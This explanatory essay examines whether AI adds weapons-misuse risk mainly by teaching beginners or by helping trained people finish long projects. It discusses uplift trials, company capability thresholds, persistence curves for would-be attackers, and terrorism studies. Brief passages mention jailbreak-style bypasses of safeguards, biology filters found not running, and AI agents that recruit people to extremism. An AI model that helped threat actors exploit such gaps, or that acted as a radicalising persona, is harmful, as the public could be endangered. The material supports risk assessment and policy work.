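# Does AI raise misuse risk by teaching beginners or by helping capable people finish?

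## How AI misuse risk is usually measured

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The term covers fraud, propaganda, hacking and help with building weapons. It excludes accidents and cases where an AI system does damage that no user wanted. A threat actor is a person or group who might attempt misuse. Analysts describe threat actors by their skill, resources, intent (whether they want to cause the harm) and persistence (how long they keep working before giving up).

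Much of the public work on measurement concerns biological weapons and, to a lesser degree, chemical ones. By July 2025 every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk, according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic prioritizes this risk mainly because of its severity, since a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target.

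### Uplift and its baseline

Assessors most want to measure uplift, the extra success a person has with an AI model compared with using the internet and other ordinary tools. A chatbot that recites a textbook tells users nothing they couldn't find in a library, so a dangerous-sounding answer is weak evidence of danger. An assessor has to ask what the same person would have managed without the model, which researchers call the counterfactual baseline. Anthropic uses the internet as that baseline because it is the easiest alternative to reach. The company says a model might be more useful because the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck.

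The baseline shifts over time because ordinary tools now include AI. If each new model is compared only with the previous year's internet, including its chatbots, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows. Companies address this by fixing the baseline at a particular date. One of Anthropic's thresholds, described below, assumes a world whose best AI models are those of 2023, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses the tools available in 2021.

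The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score the model. One example is a multiple-choice virology test with images from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Human experts score 22.1% on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Every model in Anthropic's comparison beat the experts, so the company now uses the score only to follow the trend. Such a benchmark is also limited because no human user takes part, so it measures what a model knows, not what a person could do with it. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe their team's main work of 2025 as an attempt to move beyond this and test whether a model expands harmful capability.

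A randomised trial comes closer to measuring misuse risk. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give only one group the model. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. In trials that Anthropic ran, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The average score was 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, a ratio that Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times.

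Many biologists doubt that a beginner could carry out even a good plan in a laboratory, because so much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the parts of a protocol that nobody writes down. If tacit knowledge is a big obstacle, even a perfect written guide would not be enough for a beginner to succeed.

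Anthropic concedes that trials on paper leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and "actor persistence". Researchers have since studied tacit knowledge in laboratory trials, one of which Anthropic co-sponsors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Persistence is harder to test in an experiment, because writing a plan in a two-day exercise doesn't show whether someone would have kept at it for a year.

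Anthropic's investigators, who look at real abuse of its models, use a broader definition of uplift than the thresholds for weapons do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) defines it as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, seen "through the lens of speed, scale, and depth". By that definition, AI gave uplift to someone who could have done the work anyway but used it to finish in a third of the time.

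### Company thresholds

AI companies use these measurements to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, the thresholds depend on who is getting the help and whether the weapon already exists.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has one threshold for "non-novel" weapons (CB-1) and one for "novel" weapons (CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and to deploy it. This is the threshold for beginners, meaning people who have studied some science but have no training in the particular field.

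The second threshold concerns well-resourced teams. In Anthropic's February 2026 report, the worry was that moderately resourced actors, including expert-backed teams, might produce new weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic means that a team with, say, millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programmes could use the model to carry the work from design to deployment, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The revision also lowered the bar for damage to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

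The new threshold therefore covers smaller disasters but a narrower kind of help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its next Risk Report, of 14 August, that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the threshold. It would have been hard to defend both claims under the older wording, "significantly help".

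OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) is similar. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

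Setting the thresholds out by person and by weapon shows where the companies have drawn their lines.

| | Known weapon | New weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Beginner** | Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High | No separate threshold |
| **Trained person or team** | No separate threshold | Anthropic's CB-2, OpenAI's Critical |

The top right-hand cell is empty because a model that could take a beginner as far as making a new weapon would almost certainly have triggered the other warnings first. The bottom left-hand cell matters more here. It covers trained people who can already make a known weapon, and a model would mainly save them time and trouble.

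Anthropic reasons that AI will not change much for well-resourced groups because they could already make known weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) mostly rejects this. Mowshowitz says the conclusion follows from defining a well-resourced group as one that could probably do the job, "but making it a lot easier still matters". The objection seems right, since a group that could make a weapon may still not do it, partly because of the cost and effort. But Mowshowitz doesn't think ordinary speed-ups are the main danger, and isn't very worried by the 1.42-fold gain found in a study of 2025 models. Mowshowitz worries more about speed-ups of tenfold or more, and mostly about AI that lets people do what they could not do at all.

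Safeguards can still apply where the table has an empty cell. Anthropic built its filters for the beginner's threshold, but they aim to block the same dangerous content for everyone without an approved exemption, including trained people. The gap is in what the companies measure. Biosecurity specialists who probed Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's February report generally agreed that it was a useful "force multiplier for speed and breadth of research", but found that it did not consistently produce new or creative biological insights. Anthropic judged the model to be short of the novel-weapons threshold, and had no threshold for the gain in speed.

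Elsewhere, Anthropic does worry about capable actors. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that access to frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes, and gives such dual-use dangers as the company's reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

### Why the beginner became the standard case

The most persuasive reason is that people with some scientific education vastly outnumber people with advanced training in virology or toxicology, so even a weak effect on the first group can matter more than a strong effect on the second. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 people with a basic science degree for every trained specialist, and that the same tiny share of each group wants to commit mass murder. If a model brings one beginner in ten up to the specialist's level, there are now eleven people willing and able to do it for every one before.

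This way of thinking appears throughout the official documents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, in a passage quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* (2026), warns that AI can lower expertise barriers, "allowing more actors to cause harm". Anthropic used the same assumption in May 2025 to decide how tightly to guard its models against theft. In its beginner scenario, many people would have access to a model without safeguards, and the company reasoned that this was more likely to happen through a widely shared way to bypass the safeguards than through a stolen copy.

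A second reason is the view that such attacks have been prevented so far by a lack of know-how. Terrorists have rarely used chemical and biological weapons, and casualties have been limited. If this is because people who want to use them don't know how, a patient and knowledgeable assistant removes the main protection. Anthropic describes the danger this way, writing that a sufficiently capable model "could raise novices to the level of experts". The same view helped decide which weapons the company studies. It set aside nuclear and radiological weapons in its Risk Report because access to materials holds them back, whereas knowledge can do far more to speed up chemical and biological work. Anthropic also argues that materials are becoming less of an obstacle in biology as synthetic DNA gets cheaper and standard kits and equipment get easier to buy, which makes lack of know-how a larger part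 of the remaining protection.

Convenience probably also played a part. Beginners are easy to find, and a university can supply hundreds of them. They start from a similarly low level, so a difference between two groups is easy to see. Trained virologists are scarce and busy, and they differ from one another in exactly the skills being tested, so randomly assigning a dozen of them can easily produce unequal groups. A trained person may also score well without the model, leaving little room for improvement. More data therefore exist about beginners, but this doesn't make them the more dangerous group.

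Anthropic treats its focus on non-experts as provisional. It wrote in 2025 that its evaluations focused on them, but that this was "far from the only scenario". It had consulted biodefence experts, but said that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that companies do not. In February 2026, after setting out its test results, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to tell from them how much Claude would help a real threat actor through a complex project lasting months. It gave three reasons: uncertainty about "threat actor characteristics and skill levels", disagreement among experts over tacit knowledge, and the need to test on stand-in tasks instead of the dangerous ones.

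The August report described the actors somewhat more definitely, at least for new weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced actor attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance of use after success at 5% to 20% per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, and notes that Anthropic still attaches "substantial uncertainty" to its assessment. The company also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It did so after discovering that its biological filters had not been running on its contractor platforms, The Next Web reports, so the change reflects a gap in the safeguards rather than new knowledge about the attackers. The August estimates do not measure persistence separately from the other factors in the chance of success, such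 as skill, money and luck.

The invented sum about beginners and specialists also counts every specialist with bad intent as a full threat before AI arrives, so a tool that makes the specialist's work faster or less tedious doesn't change the total. This is correct if trained people who want to do harm usually carry it through. But many long projects fail because the work drags on and the person doing it loses heart. Many of the people who could be dangerous may already know how to do the work but struggle to finish it.

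## Skill, time, persistence and intent as separate things AI can change

A long project can fail because the person lacks skill, time or persistence. AI can help with any of these problems, and the kind of help affects how much risk it adds.

AI is a skill multiplier when it lets people do what they could not have done however long they tried. It is a time multiplier when it shortens work they could have done anyway. It is a motivation multiplier when it leads people to start, resume or continue a project they would otherwise have given up or never begun.

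Saving time and adding motivation often go together. A person with the right skills finishes a project only if it takes no longer than they are willing to work on it. Suppose AI cuts a ten-month project to five months. Someone who would have worked for all ten months finishes five months early, and someone who would have quit after six months now finishes too. Only the second person raises the completion rate, the share of people who start a project and finish it. If the project is a weapon, the first person has it sooner, and the second has a weapon that would not otherwise exist.

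AI can also change persistence (P) directly. A project might still take ten months, but if AI takes over the dullest parts, someone who would have quit after six might keep going to the end.

### Telling the multipliers apart

If someone who succeeded with AI would have failed without it even with unlimited time and drive, AI supplied skill. If unlimited time and their ordinary drive would have been enough, AI acted as a time multiplier. If they would have given up however much time they had, but would have succeeded with unlimited drive too, AI acted as a motivation multiplier.

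"Unlimited time" can't include retraining, because a beginner could then take a doctorate. Righetti (2025) limits effort to two years in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, because a science graduate who spent longer learning laboratory biology could get a PhD. The test works best if the imaginary person keeps their present training and learns only what they would pick up on the job.

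*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives harmless examples of all three effects, drawing on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. One engineer said of a complex interface built with Claude, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time". The first half of the quote describes a skill multiplier and the second half a time multiplier, and the engineer may not have known which it was. Another said that Claude helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". This person was explaining why they spent more time on tasks with AI, so motivation can rise even when AI saves no time. Others said that starting a task now took less energy, which helped them overcome procrastination.

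Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked the company's staff directly what share of their work with Claude nobody would have done otherwise, and they estimated 27%. This question comes close to measuring the motivation multiplier, but the answers also include tasks outside people's expertise, where AI supplied skill, and tasks that had never been worth the time or money. Respondents were also describing their employer's product, and they were not anonymous.

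### Persistence and intent

AI can change a person's intent as well as their persistence, and the two are easy to confuse. A chatbot changes someone's intent if it convinces them that strangers deserve to die, but it only reduces the effort involved if it handles tedious paperwork for someone who already believed this. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether, before using AI, the person would have pressed a button to get the same result. If so, they already had the intent.

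*When AI Agents Recruit*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, is about intent. It warns of "agentic proselytisers", AI systems that find people vulnerable to radicalisation, contact them through invented personas and keep up a personal relationship with each one. A moderator might spot this from the extremist content, but someone who uses AI to get through tedious work doesn't need to mention a cause.

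An intermittently motivated person is someone whose intent or energy comes and goes. They might be willing to cause harm one week and not the next, so they tend to drop projects that take longer than their motivation lasts. If AI shortens a project enough, they may finish it before their motivation fades, without having become any angrier or more patient.

Righetti's model has separate parameters for perseverance and radicalisation, meaning whether a person adopts the goal at all. In the overview, Righetti gives AI no effect on either, noting only that one "could consider AI increasing motivation" and that AI might make bioterrorism more salient. In the final estimates, however, AI coaching doubles the share of science graduates who would try in a given year and leaves the share of biology PhDs unchanged. In this model, AI therefore makes beginners more likely to try but not trained people,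 which is roughly the reverse of what the hypothesis would predict.

Radicalisation in this model also includes some persistence, because Righetti counts people as having the goal only if they put in about a month of effort. That is sensible when every route takes many months. But it leaves out people who would spend only a weekend on the project, and they start to matter if AI makes the work short enough.

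Other descriptions of threat actors leave out intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes that AI developers should specify before they test a model: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Time horizon is the closest of these to persistence. Separating it from skill is useful because an evaluator could then specify a trained person who will work for only three months, which a label such as "expert" doesn't allow.

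It is less clear that AI makes people more persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, and then did three more alone. They could skip any problem and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of low persistence, separate from ability. People with AI skipped less than the control group while they had it, but after it was removed they skipped 20% of the problems, against 11% for the control group. A second trial with better controls found a smaller gap, 10% against 7%, which could be due to chance. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers skipped 13%, but they had chosen to use it that way, so this comparison isn't randomised.

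The lower skip rate with AI isn't good evidence of extra drive either. A participant could type "answer?" and receive the solution, so there was hardly any work left to persist at. T had fallen almost to nothing, and P may not have risen at all. If the same thing happens in longer projects, people will keep going for as long as AI can do the next step, and they may give up sooner when they reach one it can't do. But a 15-minute exercise for a small flat fee is not much like a project someone cares about, so this is weak evidence about determined people.

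### Five harmless cases

A trained chemist has a half-finished project, say a method for making a new dye. The chemist knows how to do the remaining steps, so AI has little skill to add. Whether it adds time or motivation depends on why the project stalled. If the chemist has small children and a heavy teaching load, and a free year would have been enough to finish, AI helps by letting the chemist do more in the time available. If the chemist has had several free summers and spent them on other things, the chemist lacked motivation rather than time. An observer who sees only that the dye got finished can't tell whether AI added time or motivation.

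A beginner makes the same dye because an AI model leads them through it step by step. This is a skill multiplier, since neither time nor drive would have been enough with their present training. They probably couldn't make the dye again without the model.

A programmer who can write every part of an application but never assembles one may lack motivation, or may not know how to join the parts, which is a separate skill. Motivation is the more likely problem if they have finished other programs, but if all their projects stopped at assembly, they may lack the skill. The same uncertainty applies to trained people in risk models, because someone with the right degree may be able to do each step of a project but not the whole.

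Another person starts a project only because AI makes success look likely. Unlimited time alone would not have led them to begin. Their intent hasn't changed either, since they would always have caused the harm if it took only the press of a button. AI has raised their motivation to start, and it can do this even if it gives no useful help. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* borrows the design theorist Donald Norman's distinction between what a tool appears to offer and what it can do. A tool that only seems useful has a "false affordance". Someone misled by such a tool will try and fail, so AI could increase the number of attempts while lowering the completion rate. The effect might be stronger among trained people, since Righetti thinks it plausible that biology PhDs who expect to succeed are willing to try more often.

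Finally, a user might give an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) a single instruction and leave it to do the rest. The user's skill, time and persistence then stop mattering because the agent does the work. The user still needs intent and access, both to a capable agent that will comply and to whatever accounts, money or materials the job requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives a schematic formula that treats a user's effective capability as a function of the user's own capability, the AI's capability and external access. In this case, the user's own capability drops out.

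If the work of misuse ever requires nothing from the user, the hypothesis is wrong. Trained people would then have no advantage, and beginners, who far outnumber them, would account for most attacks.

Expertise still helped people code with AI in early 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew their subject also got more out of each instruction. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and about five per prompt from a beginner.

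### Ability without skill

The beginner who made the dye can now do something without understanding it. Security technologist Bruce Schneier described this gap in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). Skill is what a person has learned to do, and ability is what they can get done. Schneier argues that the two were the same for most of history and that computers have separated them.

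The essay compares two kinds of hacker. In 1998, seven members of a group called L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but any damage they could do depended on skill. The second kind, "script kiddies", ran attack tools written by other people, which they barely understood. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to have the same effect far beyond hacking, as a "universal adviser" for people who want to do harm. He notes that models can already attack computer systems with little prompting.

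The rival to the hypothesis is that AI gives people ability without skill, so training no longer limits who is dangerous. New attackers would then come from everyone who intends harm, and most would have no background in the field. Under the hypothesis, training still limits who is dangerous, and AI changes how many trained people finish. The new attackers would have relevant qualifications, and many would have abandoned an earlier attempt.

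Schneier concedes that current models "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers". Anthropic found the same pattern in its coding sessions. Beginners reached a verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while people with at least an intermediate grasp of the subject did so in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, beginners abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7% of the time. Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, which could inflate the link between them. Still, the gap in abandonment suggests that skill and persistence aren't fully independent, since people who don't know what went wrong have less reason to keep going.

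The two routes to misuse also overlap, because script kiddies used tools that skilled people had to write and finish. If AI helps one trained programmer complete an attack tool, thousands of beginners may be able to use it.

Ability without skill may also become more common for reasons unrelated to misuse. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI lets people early in their careers produce good work without developing the understanding behind it, which makes them less likely to become experts. If so, there may be fewer trained people in future for the hypothesis to apply to.

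### The argument in five steps

Biosecurity researchers have usually sorted the risks of AI into two groups. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that chatbots were expected to "raise the floor" by giving knowledge to beginners, while specialised biological models would "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design more dangerous pathogens. They argue that coding agents now blur this division because they can help both beginners and experts use the specialised models. Neither group of risks covers a trained person who finally finishes something well known, which is the case the hypothesis is about.

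1. Some trained people have the intent to cause serious harm, at least at times.
2. When these people fail, they mostly fail by stopping.
3. AI makes their work substantially shorter or easier.
4. Beginners remain blocked by something that AI does not supply.
5. So most of the risk that AI adds comes from trained people who finish.

The first premise could fail because trained people who intend harm may be so rare that even if a much larger share of them finished, the added risk would be small. Schneier would expect them to be rare, on the grounds that long training also instils ethics.

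One objection to the second premise is that people often stop because they are failing. Righetti notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made sarin gas. Its members had plenty of persistence but seem to have lacked success. Righetti also suggests that many would-be attackers give up on biology because easier weapons such as explosives exist. AI would then have to make a biological weapon attractive compared with a bomb, not just quicker to produce than before. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that qualifying as a doctor or an engineer takes years of self-discipline. People who have done so may be unusually good at finishing things, which would leave AI less to add.

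The third premise is doubtful because AI mainly saves time on computer work, and the slowest parts of a physical project happen elsewhere. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* reports Claude's own estimate, from 100,000 conversations, that AI cuts the time a task takes by 80%. This excludes time spent outside the conversation, including checking the answers, and the typical task would have taken only 1.4 hours without AI. If reading and planning take up two months of a ten-month laboratory project and AI cuts that time by 80%, the project still takes 8.4 months, so someone who gives up after six months still won't finish.

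The fourth premise may stop being true as models improve. Tacit knowledge is the main candidate for what blocks beginners, but Righetti found that experts disagreed about it. Some said that new students need months to carry out laboratory protocols, even under supervision. Others replied that the protocols have become much simpler, and that AI already answers questions virologists had thought obscure to outsiders. The barrier looks even weaker for work done entirely on a computer. Righetti and colleagues describe an AI engineer with no background in biology who used a coding agent to repeat, in a weekend, a biological modelling task that had taken an expert several weeks. However, the engineer had access to published code that the expert had lacked.

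The four premises aren't enough to establish the conclusion, because it also depends on how many people are in each group. If beginners outnumber trained people by 100 to one and intent is equally common in both groups, the conclusion holds only if the gain for each trained person is more than 100 times the gain for each beginner. Suppose AI raises a trained person's chance of finishing by 20 percentage points. The conclusion fails if AI raises a beginner's chance by even 0.2 points. "Blocked" in the fourth premise therefore has to mean blocked almost completely.

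Estimates for hacking don't show AI adding more risk through trained people either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines estimates from human experts with estimates from language models standing in for them. It finds no clear correlation between an attacker's capability and how much AI raises the risk from them. For the most capable attackers, the language models' reasoning was often that AI tools would get in the way. That reasoning was about the AI of 2025, and hacking is one of the areas where AI has improved most since.

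The strong claim is that AI adds risk *mainly* by helping trained people finish, and it needs all four premises and favourable numbers. The weak claim is that AI also adds risk this way, by an amount nobody has measured. It doesn't need the fourth premise, and it needs the second to hold only to a small extent. It would be true if some trained people with intent give up for reasons that AI removes, even if most of them fail for other reasons and beginners gain more overall. A trial in which AI turned beginners into competent virologists would refute the strong claim but not the weak one.

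## How long would-be attackers keep going, and what a faster project changes

The argument's second premise is that trained people who fail to cause harm fail mostly because they give up. A direct test would require following a group of would-be attackers and recording when each one quit. The closest substitute is an estimate in Righetti's risk model of how many people who intend to build a biological weapon would still be working on it after three months, six months, a year and two years.

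### The persistence curve

Righetti starts with people who put in at least one month. Of these, an estimated 32% would last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years. Each time the required effort doubles, about half of those remaining drop out. Righetti uses the same curve for people at every level of training, partly because forecasters gave similar answers for experts and non-experts.

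The evidence behind these figures is thin. Rose Hadshar, who did much of the analysis, read accounts of 27 plots and estimated how many months each had lasted. Thirteen were plots since the Second World War that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other 14 were lone-actor plots since the attacks of September 2001, mostly with explosives. In the first group, 38% lasted at least six months and 23% at least a year, compared with 33% and 7% of the lone-actor plots. With so few cases, a single plot changes a percentage by seven or eight points. Many of the plots also ended because police arrested someone, so the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer.

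Righetti also used a dataset of how lone attackers in North America and Europe prepared. About half did something on the scale of training with firearms, and about a quarter did something on the scale of raising money. Righetti guessed how many months of effort each activity represented, and again found that about half the people dropped out at each step. Recorded attackers are probably more persistent than would-be attackers in general, since someone who plans for a month and then loses interest will probably never appear in a database. But most attackers in this dataset used guns or bombs, and people drawn to biological weapons may also be more persistent than most, so the two errors could partly cancel out.

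The forecasts came from a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Righetti reports their answers differently in the main text and the appendix. The forecast share of attackers who last three months is about 35% in the main text and 50% in the appendix. The shares for 12 months are closer, at 5% and 8%.

Finally, Righetti compared the curve with how long people persist at everyday activities, including gym membership and online courses. In a dieting trial, 44% of participants were still taking part after six months. In a study of New Year's resolutions, 49% of people reported still keeping theirs at six months. Righetti treats both figures as upper limits on the share of attackers who would still be trying at that point, since an attacker faces harder conditions than a dieter. The comparison is useful only if people abandon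 plans for mass murder for roughly the same reasons they abandon everyday goals.

In all these sources, people drop out quickly at first and more slowly later, but the dropout rates differ from source to source. Righetti's 90% range for the share who last a year is 2% to 30%.

### What a faster project changes

On this curve, the share of people still working after t months is close to 1/t, counting from the first month. About 1/T of them therefore finish a project that takes T months. If AI makes the project k times faster, it takes T/k months and about k/T of them finish, which is k times as many.

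| Length without AI | Share who reach the end | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 12 months | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 6 months | 16% | 32% | about 67% |
| 3 months | 32% | about 67% | 100% |

This calculation assumes that people's patience stays the same. The number who would work long enough to finish stops growing once the project is down to a month, because everyone counted in the curve is willing to work that long. There must also be people who would give it only a weekend or a fortnight, and a project that short could attract them, but the curve doesn't cover them.

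The table also shows that each doubling of speed adds more finishers than the one before. For a two-year project, the first doubling adds four finishers per 100 people, the second adds eight, and a third would add 16. The same speed-up could therefore matter much more once the work takes months than while it still takes years.

Righetti makes the same argument with a smaller example. Suppose eight people will work on a project for one month and two will work on it for three. One month allows one attempt, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. On average, 1.8 people succeed. If AI lets everyone fit three attempts into a month, the average rises to five.

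How much a speed-up helps depends on how steeply the curve falls, which nobody knows well. If the share still working after time t falls as 1/t^a, where a is 1 in Righetti's best guess, a speed-up of k multiplies the number of finishers by k^a. Righetti's range for a is 0.5 to 1.55, so doubling the speed could multiply the finishers by 1.4 to 2.9. Hadshar's plots give an even wider range. Halving the length of a year-long project would produce 1.7 times as many finishers based on the unconventional-weapons plots, and nearly five times as many based on the lone-actor plots.

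The k in the formula is the speed-up for the whole project, including the parts AI can't speed up. In the earlier example, AI only cut a ten-month laboratory project to 8.4 months. On the 1/t curve, that raises the share of finishers from 10% to about 12%. Even if AI did the two months of reading and planning instantly, the share would only reach 12.5%. This assumes that each person gives up after a fixed number of months, whatever the work. If people mostly give up during the reading and planning because it is dull, removing that part would raise the share by more than the formula predicts.

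AI might instead make people keep going longer, which shifts the curve. Suppose the project still takes a year but everyone keeps going twice as long before quitting. Someone who would have quit after six months now finishes, and the share of finishers again rises from 8% to 16%. If AI both halves the project's length and doubles how long people keep going, the effects multiply and 32% finish.

The two effects produce the same number of finishers, but with a faster project the harm comes after six months instead of 12, so the police have half as long to notice. Greater patience doesn't change the timing, but more people are at work in the meantime. After three months, 64% would still be working instead of 32%. Greater patience also helps people persist through laboratory work that AI can't shorten. Righetti keeps the curve fixed when estimating what AI adds, so the published risk figures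 don't include any increase in patience.

They also leave out most of what distinguishes people whose motivation comes and goes. The curve shows the total effort someone is willing to make, as if they worked until they quit for good. It doesn't show how often people drop a project and pick it up again a year later. AI could make returning easier, for instance by reminding someone where they left off, but there are no figures for how many abandoned plots could be revived this way.

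### Who gains most from the time saved

A faster project helps anyone who would otherwise run out of patience, whether or not they have training. It may help less skilled people proportionally more, because their chances depend more on how long they work. The median forecaster in Righetti's survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after 12 months.

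Suppose a graduate is willing to work for three months, and AI lets them achieve in that time what would have taken six. Their chance of success more than quadruples, from 0.8% to 3.5%. If AI makes them four times as fast, their chance rises to 7%, nearly nine times the original. Many forecasters thought biologists with laboratory PhDs were more than ten times as likely to succeed as science graduates, and the gap was widest for efforts of under six months. This suggests that trained people start with a fair chance of success, which grows more slowly with time, so the same time saving raises it by a smaller factor.

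The effect is smaller across a whole group. The curve and the forecasts together imply that about one in 100 graduates who put in at least a month would succeed, and about two in 100 if everyone worked twice as fast. Righetti calculates that 85% of the successes come from the few who work for at least six months. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed beginners up a great deal to make a large difference, because most of them would give up within three to six months.

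This calculation treats three months with AI as equal to six months without, but some of what a beginner gains in six months is hands-on practice, which a chatbot can't provide. If practice is what raises the chance from 0.8% to 3.5%, a beginner will gain less than the calculation suggests. A trained person who already has that practice would keep more of the benefit.

A larger proportional gain can also be a smaller absolute gain. Raising a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% doubles it, but raising a trained person's from 20% to 30% adds ten times as much risk per person. Still, time saved doesn't by itself favour trained people, so something else has to stop beginners for the strong claim to hold.

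### Why people stop

The curve shows how many people stop, but not whether they would have succeeded if they had carried on. Of 100 science graduates who put in a month, 92 give up before the end of a year. The forecasters' 7% implies that 93 of the 100 would have failed even if they had all stayed for the full year, so most of those who quit lacked the skill to succeed.

The opposite may be true of trained people. Righetti cites a 2024 report in which 12 experts estimated that a highly skilled person had a 55–75% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, compared with 0–5% for a novice. If those figures describe people who see the work through, more than half of the trained people who give up would have completed the laboratory work had they continued. That makes the second premise, which is only about trained people, more plausible. But the figures rest on the judgement of 12 experts, and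 some of the specialists Righetti interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle to recreate a pathogen outside their own field.

AI's effect also depends on why people stop. Boredom fits the hypothesis best, because AI can take over tedious work. It is also the hardest reason to find evidence for, since someone who drifts away from a plot leaves little trace.

The role of failure is better documented. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, published by the extremism research network GNET, argues that every failed attempt adds to the work and makes people more likely to give up. Someone may be able to learn from an AI model why an attempt failed, which they can't learn from a manual, and so carry on. In that case AI has supplied the skill to find the fault, although from the outside it looks as if it has made the person more persistent. Klempner also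 cites a study of lone actors between 1990 and 2012 in which 52.9% were socially isolated, and argues that AI can act as the partner or mentor they lack. A mentor might keep someone going through encouragement alone, which would be a gain in motivation rather than skill.

Arrest probably explains few of the departures in the first few months, at least among lone actors. In one study Righetti cites, lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, and 80% went more than a year. Terrorist groups averaged 370 days, and only half lasted more than a year. These figures leave out anyone the police never caught. A shorter project would noticeably reduce a group's risk of arrest, while greater patience would give the police more time to catch it.

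Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, writing in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), suggest that terrorists may have made limited use of AI tools partly because they worry about surveillance. Someone nervous about leaving records may be more afraid to use a chatbot than a library book.

Others stop because they find an easier weapon. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists choose attack methods that are cheap, simple and already at hand, and that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without giving them new capabilities. If AI halves the time needed for every kind of attack, it doesn't change which one is easiest.

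### Lack of capability or lack of motivation

Klempner claims that capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but causing it takes knowledge. Klempner works for Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety problems, and so has a commercial interest in people taking the danger seriously. But many biosecurity researchers hold the same view.

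The essayist Gwern Branwen takes nearly the opposite position in *Terrorism Is Not Effective*. Very destructive attacks that need little skill have long been possible, yet terrorists seldom attempt them. Most terrorists are impulsive and prepare badly, and the most common casualty count per attack is close to zero. Branwen concludes that killing people is not their main goal. If this is right, AI could make mass killing much easier without many terrorists attempting it.

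Branwen's evidence counts against the simple view that attackers do as much harm as their skills allow, but it less clearly shows that their intent is weak. Impulsive people who plan inconsistently are also the most likely to abandon a long project, so the same record could come from people who wanted to kill but didn't persist. The evidence also covers terrorists in general, few of whom have scientific training, and a handful of unusual scientists would hardly show up in it.

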